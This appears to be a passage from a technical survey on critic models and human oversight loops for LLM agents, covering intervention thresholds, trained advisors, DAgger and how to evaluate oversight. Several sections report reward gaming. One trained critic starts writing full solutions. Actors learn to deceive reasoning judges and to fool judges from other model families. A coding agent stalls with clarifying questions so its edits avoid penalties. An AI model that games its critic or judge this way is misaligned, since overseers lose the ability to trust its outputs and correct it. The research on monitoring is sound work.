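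This can happen even with an AUROC of 0.94, because AUROC measures how well the critic ranks stored steps, not how many false alarms it raises at a given threshold. In the HotPotQA run with 11 disruptions, 78 of the 100 tasks had at least three interventions, although the actor alone failed only 42. So at least 36 tasks that the actor could complete alone had three or more interventions.

Vasudev and colleagues' estimates only partly support their conclusion that the critic's accuracy matters less than how the actor takes correction. A perfect critic would add little to the success rate, but it would prevent nearly all of the damage that correction caused. If the critic had undone actions only on tasks that were going to fail, MiniMax would have gained 4.0 points on HotPotQA instead of losing about 26. The other two actors would have gained 4.7 and 7.7 points.

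Changing the wording of the feedback had mixed effects. Removing the warning's text raised Qwen's score on HotPotQA from 49.7% to 52.0% but lowered GLM's from 71.0% to 68.7%. As described, a warning without text should not affect the actor, so Qwen should have scored about 57%, as it did without a critic. The gap suggests that differences of this size can arise by chance. In another test, the actor's own model wrote an explanation of what might be wrong. Qwen's score rose to 54.0%, still below its score without a critic, and MiniMax's fell from 36.7% to 24.7%. These explanations gave the actor no new knowledge, and such feedback also helped little in Yen and colleagues' experiments with written critiques.

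### Choosing between finished attempts

A critic can avoid disrupting the actor by waiting until the actor has made two independent attempts, then picking the better one. Vasudev and colleagues calculated how much this could improve results on HotPotQA if the critic always chose correctly, and compared that with the gain from the perfect critic that undoes actions only on failing tasks.

| Actor | One attempt | Perfectly chosen interventions | Perfect choice between two attempts |
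|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 64.7% | 68.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 75.0% | 77.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 68.0% | 75.0% |

Choosing between attempts has the higher ceiling for every actor, by two to seven points, and a wrong choice loses only what a second attempt might have gained. It takes about twice as much computation, though, and the actor tends to fail the same questions twice, which limits the gain. If Qwen's attempts had failed independently of each other, at least one would have succeeded $1 - 0.43^2 \approx 82\%$ of the time, but the actual figure was 68%.

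A real critic will sometimes choose wrongly. Vasudev and colleagues looked at tasks where one attempt had succeeded and the other had failed. The critic picked the successful attempt in 7 of 11 cases (64%) for GLM and 2 of 8 (25%) for Qwen. These samples are tiny, but they give no reason to expect a real critic to come near the ceiling.

The method also fails when the attempts have lasting effects. If the actor completes two attempts at buying shades, it places two orders on the user's card, and if one is the wrong size, choosing the other does not cancel it. If one attempt deletes the only copy of a file, the critic can recognise the better attempt, but choosing it does not restore the file.

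A simulated environment avoids this if the program can copy it. *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (2026) describes a setup that restores a separate virtual machine to the agent's current state for each candidate action. The agent continues for several steps in each copy, a model compares the results, and the program carries out only the best run's first action on the main machine. But the copies don't include anything outside the machine, so if an agent in one of them pressed "Buy Now" in a real online shop, the shop would receive a real order.

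For a purchase, the program could instead stop both attempts just before the actor places the order and have the critic compare the two filled shopping carts. This would be harder than judging a finished task because the critic couldn't see the outcome.

### Learning whether and where to intervene

A high risk of failure doesn't always mean that intervening will help. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Calibration Is Not Control* by replaying ALFWorld trajectories up to a certain point and trying each option from there: let the actor continue, hand the task to an expert, or give up. When the predicted risk of failure was above 70%, handing over was the best option in 46% of cases, and giving up was best in 48%, because even the expert could not complete the task. Recalibrating the risk score doesn't help, because two cases with the same risk can need opposite decisions.

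Zhang and colleagues then trained one predictor on whether the actor failed and an otherwise identical one on how well the handover turned out. Regret, the average shortfall from the best available option, was 0.51 for the predictor trained on failure and 0.09 for the one trained on handover outcomes. In a live test on 300 new tasks, a controller trained on the outcomes of intervening handed 35% of tasks to GPT-5.4 and completed 45%, while one that reacted to predicted failure handed over 48% and completed 37%. The improvement was small on two reasoning benchmarks. In this study the stronger model takes over the task, so the results don't show whether the original actor would have used advice well.

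An actor's uncertainty is also an unreliable guide to when to intervene. *Same Signal, Opposite Meaning* (2026) found that high uncertainty can be a reason to intervene in one environment but not in another, where it can be a reason to hold back, and that this can also change with the model. On a fact-checking benchmark, a method that used uncertainty in the wrong direction needed 16 times as much computation and lowered success from 37.0% to 32.2%.

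The most detailed study dates from October 2026. Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *From Uncertainty to Action*, took 1,864 trajectories from ALFWorld, WebShop and AppWorld, a set of simulated phone and web apps that the agent controls by writing code. At every step before the last, they tried four kinds of correction and let the actor finish each time, which came to about 82,000 continuations:

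- The actor's own model reflects on its progress towards the goal.
- A critic checks the work in a copy of the environment and suggests a corrected next action.
- A stronger model writes the next action.
- An adviser reads the trajectory together with a note of mistakes the actor often makes on other tasks, and recommends what to do next.

The corrections overlapped moderately in which failed tasks they could save, but hardly at all in the best step to intervene. The best step also differed from the step where the actor had gone wrong. In AppWorld tasks that could be saved, the most helpful interventions came around the middle of the trajectory, while a model that looked for the first error usually placed it in the last third. Correcting a step judged wrong even helped less than correcting one judged right.

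Li and colleagues used these results to train a monitor called VoS, which uses 14 measures of the actor's uncertainty to predict how much a correction at each step would change the final score. VoS intervenes at most once per task, and only if the predicted gain exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold so that VoS would disturb at most a chosen share (between 5% and 30%) of the successful trajectories in the training data.

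VoS beat the unaided actor in all 12 settings tested, by 7.8 points on average. About two thirds of the total gain came from ALFWorld, where one actor rose from 52.5% to 71.1% when VoS intervened during the task. Intervening in every task brought the same actor to 69.0%, so most of the improvement came from the advice, and choosing when to give it added about two points. The choice mattered much more on AppWorld, where intervening in every task lowered the same actor's score by 9.9 points, while VoS raised it by about one.

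Letting VoS choose among the four kinds of correction worked no better than always using the adviser with the note of common mistakes. The uncertainty measures could indicate which tasks to correct but not which correction to use. VoS also needs new training data for each combination of task, actor and correction, as well as the actor's token probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide.

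Zhao and colleagues train a critic to decide, before each action, whether to let the action run, redirect the actor with advice, or pause and ask a person. The critic should pause only when the actor needs information, permission or access that a person has to supply, such as a missing password. It should leave programming mistakes for the actor to fix. They report gains in task completion of up to 14%.

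### Why the results differ

DeAction checks whether an action serves the user's request, so an honest attempt at a hard task should pass. Vasudev and colleagues' critic predicts failure, so it may flag every step of a hard task, including the right ones. DeAction accordingly interfered less. It flagged about one step in six, while the failure predictor, using its raw probabilities, intervened between 2.4 and 2.8 times per HotPotQA task, though the actor could finish many of those tasks in a step or two.

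DeAction also tells the actor what is wrong, while the failure predictor's warning doesn't help the actor find a mistake. Teo and colleagues' results suggest that useful content can matter a lot. Their helper models interrupted early and often, yet across puzzles, mathematics and code they corrected a wrong answer in 25.5% of the cases where they intervened and made a right answer wrong in only 5.4%. Since the student got 43% right alone, the recovery rate was roughly 45% and the disruption rate roughly 13%, which gives a threshold of only about 0.22. The helpers were much stronger than the student and often revealed most of the solution.

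Some of the difference comes from the actor. With the same failure predictor, GLM's score on HotPotQA barely changed, while MiniMax's fell by about 26 points. But the predictor was also least accurate for MiniMax, with an AUROC of 0.90, and recalibration reduced its interventions by 71% for GLM but only 3% for MiniMax. MiniMax may be unusually sensitive to correction, but it also received more corrections.

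How much a critic can rescue depends on the type of task. DeAction raised Claude's completion rate on attacked tasks from 44% to 76%. Claude had failed 56% of the tasks without it, so the critic must have rescued at least 57% of those failures, compared with 12% in the ALFWorld pilot. An attacker's instruction is a visible cause of failure that the critic can point out, and the actor can already do the user's task once it ignores that instruction. Recovery is harder for an actor that fails because it can't find the soap.

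The two studies therefore conflict less than they appear to. Both found little benefit on ordinary tasks, and DeAction's large gains came from tasks under attack. The VoS results in ALFWorld show that advice containing relevant experience can help on ordinary tasks too. Vasudev and colleagues' actors gained almost nothing in the same environment, though the limit of 15 actions may have left them too few steps to use any correction. No study has yet run these critics with the same actors on the same tasks, so nobody knows how much each difference contributes.

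### A pilot on 50 tasks

Since results vary so much, Vasudev and colleagues recommend a small trial before switching a critic on. The procedure is:

1. Choose 50 to 100 tasks that resemble the intended use. Fix the actor, the critic, its threshold and the type of correction.
2. Run every task once without the critic and once with it, from the same starting state.
3. Count the tasks that fail both times, succeed both times, change from failure to success, and change from success to failure.
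4. Calculate $p$, $r$ and $d$, and from them the threshold $p^* = d/(r+d)$.
5. Switch the critic on only if $p$ is above $p^*$ by a safety margin.

They don't specify the margin. The ALFWorld pilot suggests that the margin should be wide, or the trial larger, if the actor rarely succeeds or rarely fails, because either $d$ or $r$ then depends on only a few tasks.

Running the actor a second time without the critic also helps, because it shows how often outcomes change by chance. Qwen completed 57% of HotPotQA tasks in one attempt and 68% in at least one of two. If the two attempts were equally good, about 11 tasks in 100 changed from success to failure with no critic involved, as many as the 11 disruptions in the run described earlier. Without this comparison, a designer could blame or credit the critic for changes that happened by chance. Li and colleagues made a similar correction for VoS,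 which remained the best method in 10 of the 12 settings.

A pilot that counts only completed tasks will miss some of the value of a critic like DeAction. An agent can finish the user's task and also leak a password, and the table of outcomes would record a success. For critics that guard against attacks or irreversible errors, the pilot should count harmful actions separately and include some attacked tasks. It also needs a test environment that the program can fully reset, because the version without the critic will carry out the actions the critic is meant to stop.

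The result applies only to the combination tested. Vasudev and colleagues doubt that rates measured on question answering would hold for coding. A new version of the actor may also fail less often, which lowers $p$ and can make a critic that used to help harmful.

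## Training the critic and the actor on the loop's results

If a pilot shows that a critic causes about as many failures as it prevents, the designer can switch it off or train it to give better advice. Each run of the loop already records what the critic wrote, what the actor did next and whether the task succeeded, and the designer can use these records to train both the critic and the actor.

### Rewarding advice by what happens next

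Caddie, the method that *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* introduced in October 2026, trains a critic without any examples of good criticism. It measures only whether the actor succeeds after reading the advice. The actor's weights stay frozen. In the main experiments, the actor and the critic both start as Qwen3-4B, a small open model. Training repeats these steps:

1. The actor starts a task, and the program stops it at a random step, usually one of the first ten.
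2. The critic reads everything up to that point and writes 16 critiques, each with a short analysis and some advice.
3. The program returns to the same state for each critique, and the actor reads that critique and continues to the end of the task.
4. Each critique earns a reward that depends on whether the actor succeeded.
5. The program changes the critic's weights so that it becomes more likely to write the critiques that did better than the others.

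If the actor continues $N$ times after critique $i$, the reward and the advantage are

$$R_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} R(\tau^{(i,n)}), \qquad \hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mu_R}{\sigma_R}.$$

Here $R(\tau^{(i,n)})$ is 1 if the $n$-th continuation completes the task and 0 if it fails. The mean $\mu_R$ and standard deviation $\sigma_R$ are computed over all the critiques written at that point. Training makes critiques with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

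Suppose the actor has to put a clean bar of soap in a cabinet but is carrying it there unwashed. The critic writes four critiques, and the actor continues the task five times after each one.

| Critique | Successes | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The task asks for clean soap, and this bar hasn't been washed." | 5 of 5 | 1.0 | 1.39 |
| "Check the task again before you put the soap away." | 3 of 5 | 0.6 | 0.28 |
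| "You are on the right track." | 2 of 5 | 0.4 | −0.28 |
| "Look for a different bar of soap." | 0 of 5 | 0.0 | −1.39 |

The mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation about 0.36, so the first critique has an advantage of 0.5/0.36, or 1.39. Since all four critiques start from the same state, none gets credit for an easy task.

The main experiments used one continuation per critique, so every reward was 0 or 1. These rewards are noisy, because a critique that leads to success 60% of the time scores 0 the other 40%. Using five continuations per critique gave similar final results but took more compute.

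The advantage compares critiques only with each other, so the critic learns which advice is best at a given moment but not whether giving no advice would have been better. If all 16 critiques ruin a task that the actor would have completed alone, they get the same reward, and the program discards the group. The researchers also tried subtracting the actor's success rate without a critique, which would penalise harmful critiques directly. This version improved quickly at first and later fell behind, but the comparison used single runs on only 20 tasks.

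No person takes part in this training. Questions in MuSiQue, one of the benchmarks, require combining two to four facts, and the program compares the actor's answer with a stored one. ALFWorld signals when a household task is complete. Tasks without such an automatic check would need a person or another model to judge the outcomes.

### What the trained critic achieved

The table gives the percentage of tasks completed with Qwen3-4B as the actor. In the first MuSiQue column the actor searches 20 supplied passages, and in the second it searches Wikipedia. Kimi K3 is a much larger open model.

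| Critic | MuSiQue, supplied passages | MuSiQue, Wikipedia | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.6 | 10.4 | 23.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 23.3 | 16.1 | 20.2 |
| Kimi K3, untrained | 29.1 | 19.2 | 30.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained with Caddie | 46.9 | 21.1 | 49.7 |

The small critic model lowered the actor's score in ALFWorld before training but more than doubled it afterwards, although the training covered only three of the six types of household task. With supplied passages, the small actor and its critic together also beat Kimi K3 working alone, which scored 38.6%. With Wikipedia, the trained critic's lead over Kimi K3 as critic was within the margin of error.

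Training the actor directly worked slightly better than giving it a critic. It raised the actor's score from 21.6% to 49.7% when passages were supplied. When the researchers then froze the improved actor and trained a critic for it, the score rose to 63.6%. Designers who can train both models therefore have reason to do so. Those who use a commercial model over the internet usually can't change its weights, so they can train only the critic.

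The critic also helped actors that were not used in its training. With supplied passages, three larger models gained 9.3 to 13.2 points. With Wikipedia, Kimi K3 gained 6.2 points, but the other two gained only 0.8 each, which could be due to chance.

The researchers then tried the two MuSiQue critics on web research and simulated customer service, with two actors. The critic trained with Wikipedia raised the average score in all six combinations of actor and task, by 1.0 to 7.8 points. The one trained with supplied passages raised it in five but lowered the larger actor's score on web research from 48.8% to 44.5%. These tests had only 20 to 64 tasks each, so the smaller differences mean little.

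In one customer-service task, a customer wanted both a new delivery address and a different watch, but changing the watch locks the address. The trained critic told the actor to change the address first, and both changes went through. With an untrained critic, the actor changed the watch first and had to pass the customer to a human.

The best advice also depended on the actor. On web research tasks, the smaller actor tended to stop before it had enough evidence and gained most from suggestions about what to search for. The larger actor tended to keep searching after it had found the answer, so it gained most from advice to stop and answer.

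### Three ways to call the critic

During training, the program calls Caddie's critic at a random step within a set window. It could also call the critic with a fixed probability at every step. In the main tests, the actor decides when to call the critic, using a tool that it can call up to three times per task. The prompts encourage the actor to use this tool, and the ALFWorld prompt includes an instruction to request at least one review.

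Giving advice on a fixed schedule is simple, but small changes in timing can matter a lot. On MuSiQue with supplied passages, the small actor completed 17.8% of tasks when the advice came at step 3, 30.9% at step 4 and 33.7% at step 5. It completed 21.6% without a critic in the main test, so advice at step 3 may have lowered its success rate.

If the actor decides when to call the critic, nobody has to fix the step in advance, but actors don't always choose well. In one comparison using Wikipedia, a larger actor completed 25.9% of tasks when it received advice at step 4 and 19.1% when it could ask at most once, at a step it chose.

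The actor has to request this check, so it doesn't protect against mistakes the actor is confident about. The program still has to check critical actions itself.

### When the critic solves the task itself

Caddie's critic has instructions not to complete the task, but the reward doesn't enforce them. The researchers trained it on step-by-step mathematics, and after a few hundred training steps it began writing out full solutions for the actor to copy.

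The reward formula explains why. A correct solution that the actor always copies earns a reward of 1, while a hint leaves the actor room to fail. The solution's lead over critique $i$ is

$$\hat{A}_{\text{sol}} - \hat{A}_i = \frac{1 - R_i}{\sigma_R},$$

which is positive unless critique $i$ also succeeds every time. In the soap example, a full solution would have an advantage about 1.11 higher than the advice to check the task again.

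Such a critic can raise the success rate, but it has become a second actor. It may not help a different actor or work on a new kind of task, and nobody independently judges its solution. The researchers therefore recommend the method for tasks that nobody can solve until the actor gathers more information.

This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In the watch example, the critic wrote out the function call and its arguments. On a research question where the actor had already found the evidence, the critic supplied the final answer. A designer can check for this by reading a sample of critiques and counting how many contain the next action or the answer.

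### Teaching the actor to use criticism

The method in *The Lighthouse of Language*, critique-guided improvement (CGI), trains both the critic and the actor, because good critiques don't help an actor that doesn't know how to use them. At each step, the actor proposes five actions. The critic assesses whether each one contributes to the task, is possible and is efficient, then gives it a grade and suggests a revision. The actor reads these critiques and writes the action it will carry out.

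To train the critic, the researchers had GPT-4 critique the actor's proposals by comparing them with an expert's trajectory. They kept only the critiques from attempts that earned the full reward, and trained Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, to write similar ones.

They then trained the actor, also Llama-3-8B, in three rounds. In each round, it worked with the critic, and they kept its successful trajectories as training data. The main part of the training maximises

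$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta(\tau \mid x)\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta(a'_t \mid \tau'_t, c_t)\right].$$

The first term trains the actor to reproduce a successful trajectory $\tau$ for task $x$. The second trains it to write the revised action $a'_t$ given the history $\tau'_t$ and the critiques $c_t$.

The table shows average scores in WebShop, ScienceWorld (simulated school science experiments) and TextCraft (making items from Minecraft recipes).

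| Actor | No critic | Actor criticises itself | GPT-4o as critic | Trained critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 12.7 | 10.2 | 32.3 | 61.4 |
| Trained on expert trajectories | 51.7 | 34.1 | 54.0 | 62.2 |
| After three rounds of CGI | – | – | – | 74.2 |

Training on expert trajectories greatly improved the actor when it worked alone, but hardly improved it when it worked with the critic. One explanation is that expert trajectories contain no critiques, so the actor learned to repeat the expert's actions and became less responsive to advice. A better actor also makes fewer mistakes for a critic to correct, which could partly explain why the gain was smaller with the critic.

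A further test supports the first explanation. When the researchers left the pairs of critiques and revised actions out of the first round of training, the average score with the critic fell from 68.5 to 50.4. The loss was 5.4 points in WebShop but 22 in TextCraft and 27 in ScienceWorld.

In WebShop, CGI scored 76.2, while an actor that trained repeatedly on its own successes, without a critic, scored 78.2. CGI led by 13 and 37 points in the other two environments. The larger lead, in ScienceWorld, calls for some caution because the paper describes the training tasks as a sample from the test set. This may be a wording error, but any overlap with the evaluation tasks would inflate the score.

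### Keeping the critic up to date

As an actor learns, it stops making some mistakes and others become more important. An actor new to WebShop may buy the wrong type of product, while an experienced one may get everything right except the size. Criticism that helped the new actor would be of little use to the experienced one.

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *No More Stale Feedback*, examined this by collecting failed attempts from early, middle and late in an actor's training. The most common causes of failure shifted in all four of their environments. Their method, ECHO, therefore trains the actor and the critic together. The actor makes an attempt, which a reward model scores at $s_o$, between 0 and 1. The critic writes eight critiques, the actor attempts the task again with each one, and the critic earns a reward based on the new score $s_r$:

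$$g = \ln\frac{1.1 - s_o}{1.1 - s_r}.$$

The critic receives a reward of about 0.05 for raising an attempt's score from 0.10 to 0.15, but about 0.29 for raising it from 0.90 to 0.95. The critic therefore has a stronger incentive to find the last small error in an attempt that is nearly right.

Li and colleagues tested whether the critic has to keep learning by freezing it and leaving everything else the same. The scores below are with Qwen3-4B as the actor. In DeepSearch, the actor answers questions by searching.

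| Training | WebShop | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | DeepSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor alone | 82.4 | 87.5 | 79.1 | 33.3 |
| Actor with a frozen critic | 83.6 | 85.8 | 68.6 | 40.3 |
| Actor and critic together | 90.0 | 91.3 | 82.9 | 47.3 |

In ScienceWorld, the actor scored more than ten points lower when trained with the frozen critic than when trained without a critic. A second actor scored nine points lower in the same comparison, but the frozen critic helped it in ALFWorld. An outdated critic is therefore a risk mainly in some environments, and its effect can depend on the actor.

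Caddie's results are consistent with this. With supplied passages, the critic trained with the original actor raised the improved actor's score by only 2.0 points, while the critic trained with the improved actor raised it by 13.9. With Wikipedia, a setting in which the newer critic had no training, the two critics did about equally well.

*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) adds that an actor's ability to carry out advice also changes, so advice that was once too difficult may become useful. Its method alternates between training the critic with the actor fixed and using the new critic's advice to improve the actor.

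### Where human data enters

None of these experiments used an overseer's own decisions, but a working loop collects three kinds of them. The examples come from the order for 66-by-66-inch window shades.

| What the person does | Example | What it can train |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects an action | "Go back and select 66 by 66 inches" | The actor |
| Prefers one action to another | Selecting 66 by 66 inches is better than "custom" | A reward model that scores the actor's actions |
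| Judges an alert | "You were right to stop this" or "False alarm" | The critic |

#### Corrections as demonstrations

An actor trained only on expert demonstrations doesn't learn to recover from mistakes the expert never makes, such as landing on the wrong product page while shopping. Once the actor makes such a mistake, it is in a situation it has never seen, where it is more likely to make another. In the worst case, the total error grows with the square of the number of steps, so doubling the length of a task quadruples the error.

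Dataset Aggregation (DAgger), a method from 2011, collects the expert's answers in the situations that the actor itself reaches. In round $i$, a mixture of the expert policy $\pi_e$ and the actor's current policy $\pi_{\theta_i}$ chooses the actions:

$$\mu_i = \beta_i \pi_e + (1 - \beta_i)\pi_{\theta_i}$$

The expert's share $\beta_i$ usually shrinks towards zero over the rounds. At every state $s$ along the way, the expert states what it would do, $a_e$, even if the actor did something else. The program adds these pairs to the earlier data,

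$$\mathcal{D}_{i+1} = \mathcal{D}_i \cup \{(s, a_e)\},$$

and trains the actor on the whole collection. The worst-case error then grows only in proportion to the number of steps.

Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, applied this to agents that repair software, with a larger model as the expert. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real repair tasks, their 4-billion-parameter model solved 27.3% and their 8-billion-parameter model solved 29.8%. The best of the other training methods they tried scored 3.9 and 3.6 points lower, respectively.

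The expert answered at every step, which would be tedious for a person. *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* (2025) raises two other objections. Many actions prove right or wrong only later, so judging each one immediately makes little sense. DAgger also trusts the expert completely, although experts make mistakes.

In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025), the actor begins the task and an expert model takes over at a random point. A person will find it easier to take over once something has gone wrong. The robotics study *RePO-VLA* (2026) describes a similar method in which the expert can be a human operator, and it warns against treating the actions that led to the failure as part of the demonstration. If the overseer takes over the order for shades and fixes it, the actor should therefore learn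 from the steps after the takeover and not from its own selection of "custom".

#### Preferences and verdicts

People can often tell which of two actions is better even if they can't say what the best one would be. When an overseer rejects an action and accepts the actor's next proposal, the program can record the pair as a preference. A reward model $R$ can then learn from many such pairs, usually on the assumption that, in situation $x$, a person prefers $y_0$ to $y_1$ with probability

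$$P(y_0 \succ y_1 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(R(x, y_1) - R(x, y_0)\right)}.$$

If the first action scores one point higher, the model predicts that people will prefer it about 73% of the time. The actor then trains to choose high-scoring actions. A comparison gives less detail than a correction, because a preference for 66 by 66 inches over "custom" doesn't show whether a third option would be better.

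The overseer's verdicts on alerts can train the critic directly, because each one labels an alert as correct or as a false alarm. But the verdicts cover only actions that the critic flagged. A critic trained only on them may learn to raise fewer false alarms, but it gets no examples of the errors it missed. The overseer should therefore also judge a random sample of the actions that the critic did not flag.

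Training a critic on careless verdicts can teach it to make the same mistakes. Most of the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a dangerous command, and a critic trained on their verdicts would learn to approve such commands too. Corrections are probably safer to train on, since a person has to understand the problem to write one.

Cursor, which makes a coding agent, already trains it on real users' behaviour. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe turning users' reactions into rewards and releasing a new version of the model as often as every five hours. In a comparison between versions, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. These are the company's own figures. Users' reactions are also less precise than an overseer's verdict on a particular action.

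### When the actor learns to satisfy the critic

If the critic's approval is the actor's reward, training favours any change that leads to fewer objections, whether the actor makes fewer mistakes or makes mistakes that the critic doesn't detect.

Suppose 30 of an actor's 100 purchases are wrong and the critic catches 24 of them. If training eliminates those 24 errors, the actor improves, but the critic misses all six that remain. Its recall falls from 80% to zero even though the critic hasn't changed. The designer might conclude from the lack of alerts that the actor no longer makes mistakes.

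Further training can increase the number of errors the critic misses. For example, an actor might learn that a critic rarely objects if an earlier search included "66 by 66". It would then have an incentive to run that search regardless of what it buys.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested this with models that write answers instead of carrying out actions. They used a large model's scores as the standard of quality and trained smaller judges to imitate them. They then trained other models to get high scores from the small judges. When the judge gave a score without reasoning first, the trained model's score from that judge kept rising while its score from the large model began to fall.

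Models trained with judges that reasoned before scoring learned to deceive those judges. The models also scored well with the large model, which made the problem seem solved until Liu and colleagues read their answers. The deception also worked on GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training, and it placed a small model above much stronger ones in the creative-writing part of a public benchmark. Checking the actor with a second, stronger critic would not have revealed the deception.

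*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) describes a similar result in mathematics, where a judge approved more and more of a model's answers while their accuracy stayed flat. Judges from other model families also missed the errors that this judge missed.

Real users don't fully prevent this either. Cursor's agent received no penalty for code it hadn't written, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, which are normally a sign of caution. Jackson and colleagues noticed the problem because they were monitoring how often the agent edited code, and they changed the reward. They argue that real users are harder to fool than a simulated test, which is plausible for faults that users notice.

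Caddie avoids one form of the problem because its actor is never trained, so it can't learn to deceive the critic. The critic could still learn to exploit a faulty outcome check. ECHO is at greater risk because its actor and critic both learn from the same reward model and can both pick up its mistakes.

Fresh judgements from outside the training loop make a reward model harder to exploit. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) describes training a model for four rounds, with new preferences collected on its latest outputs before each round. The reward model became harder to exploit with each round, particularly when it was trained on the preferences from all rounds together. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some exploitation remained after the fourth. A larger reward model supplied the preferences instead of people, and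 the trained model was very small, so the study does not show how many rounds a real system would need.

The checks also need to include examples that weren't used to tune the critic. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a judge agreed with human labels on 80% of the examples used to tune it, but on only 51.9% of the full set.

After each round of training, the overseer should therefore judge a random sample of the new actor's actions without seeing the critic's verdicts. At least some of these judgements should stay out of the training data, so that neither model can adapt to them. If the critic approves more actions than before but the overseer doesn't, the actor is probably learning to satisfy the critic.

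## Measuring whether the whole loop works

A better critic doesn't help if the human overseer approves its alerts without reading them, and careful review achieves little if the actor ignores the feedback. A designer therefore has to measure the actor, the critic and the overseer together.

### Following 1,000 actions through the loop

As an illustration, suppose an actor proposes 1,000 critical actions, each of which completes a different task, and 200 of them are misaligned. The critic catches 80% of the misaligned actions and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. The person stops 90% of the misaligned actions they review and wrongly blocks 5% of the good ones.

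| | Misaligned actions | Aligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed by the actor | 200 | 800 |
| Flagged by the critic | 160 | 80 |
| Stopped by the person | 144 | 4 |
| Carried out | 56 | 796 |

The 56 misaligned actions that go ahead are the 40 the critic missed and the 16 the person approved. After each of the 144 correct stops, the person gives feedback and the actor tries again. If 60% of these retries succeed, the actor completes about 86 more tasks. Its total with the loop is then 796 + 86 = 882 tasks, compared with 800 without it, assuming that the four wrongly blocked tasks stay unfinished.

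If $m$ is the share of actions that are misaligned, $c$ the critic's recall and $h$ the chance that the person stops a misaligned action they review, the share of misaligned actions carried out is

$$m\,(1 - c\,h) = 0.2 \times (1 - 0.8 \times 0.9) = 0.056.$$

Even a perfect reviewer would leave 40 misaligned actions, because those actions never reach the reviewer. A reviewer who stopped only 13.6% of the misaligned actions they received, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did, would leave 178 in total.

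### When errors are rare

Now suppose the actor is much better and only 20 of the 1,000 actions are misaligned, while the critic and the person perform as before.

| | 200 misaligned | 20 misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts | 160 | 16 |
| False alarms | 80 | 98 |
| Precision | 67% | 14% |
| Alerts per misaligned action stopped | 1.7 | 7.9 |
| Review time per misaligned action stopped | 55 seconds | 4.4 minutes |

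The last row assumes 33 seconds per alert, the median time for the consequence statements in Hossain and colleagues' study.

The reviewer now receives fewer than half as many alerts, but would be right 86% of the time by approving all of them unread. The reviewer therefore learns from experience that approving is safe, in addition to any fatigue from repetition. If $h$ drops to 50% as a result, the loop stops 8 of the 20 misaligned actions instead of 14. To keep precision at 67%, the critic would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 10% to about 0.8%.

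Precision depends on how common errors are, which is why a benchmark with many errors flatters a critic. If $a$ is the share of aligned actions that the critic wrongly flags,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{m\,c}{m\,c + (1 - m)\,a}.$$

On Ning and colleagues' benchmark, DeAction with GPT-5.1 Thinking had a precision of 90% and wrongly flagged about 7% of aligned actions. If 2% of actions were misaligned, the same recall and false-alarm rate would give a precision of about 19%.

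The InferAct experiments show the same effect. Fang and colleagues measure effective reliability, the number of true alerts minus the number of false alarms, divided by the total number of alerts. It is negative when most alerts are false. With GPT-4-Turbo, all seven critics scored at least 0.38 in WebShop, where 67% of the purchases were wrong and flagging every purchase would have scored 0.34. In ALFWorld, where 17% of the trajectories were wrong, all seven scored zero or less.

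Benchmarks rich in errors are still necessary, because a test with only 20 misaligned actions gives an imprecise estimate of recall. If the critic catches 16 of them, its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%. If it catches 160 out of 200, the range is 74% to 85%. A designer can measure recall on an error-rich benchmark and the false-alarm rate on ordinary work, then use the formula to estimate precision in deployment. This works only if the errors in the benchmark resemble the ones the actor makes in deployment.

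### What to report

The table gives the main measures for the first version of the example. The delay assumes that a check takes four seconds, as in InferAct's shopping tasks, and that the person responds immediately.

| Measure | Actor alone | With the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned actions carried out, per 1,000 | 200 | 56 |
| Tasks completed | 80% | 88% |
| Reviews per task | 0 | 0.24 |
| Reviewer's time per task | 0 | 0.13 minutes |
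| Good actions blocked, per 1,000 | 0 | 4 |
| Average delay per task | 0 | 12 seconds |
| Tasks completed on new tasks | Needs a separate test | Needs a separate test |

An average delay can hide long waits on individual tasks. If the reviewer is at lunch, an alert may hold up one task for an hour while the other tasks take no longer than usual, so an evaluation should report the longest delays as well as the average.

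For the last row, the designer sets aside tasks that nobody has given feedback on and runs them with and without the lessons stored from earlier tasks.

*HAS-Bench* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measures many of these quantities on 397 tasks, including customer service, coding and research. It runs the same tasks with the agent working alone and with a simulated person who answers questions, comments on drafts and approves risky actions. It measures safety first in the final state and then separately in every action on the way. The second check can catch harm that leaves no trace in the final state.

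They also report a rescue rate, the share of tasks the agent fails alone but completes with a person. Like the recovery rate, it can mislead without the number of tasks lost. On 31 airline tasks, GPT-4.1 had a rescue rate of 7.7%, yet its success rate fell from 16.1% alone to 9.7% with the simulated person. These percentages imply that the collaboration rescued two of the 26 tasks GPT-4.1 had failed alone and lost four of the five it had completed.

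More human involvement can also add turns without improving the result. In one airline task, the agent alone booked the wrong cabin and changed the booking without permission. When a simulated person answered its questions and approved the change, the agent booked the right cabin and had permission for the change. When the simulated person took the lead, the result was equally good, but the task took 50% more turns.

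### Comparisons that isolate each role

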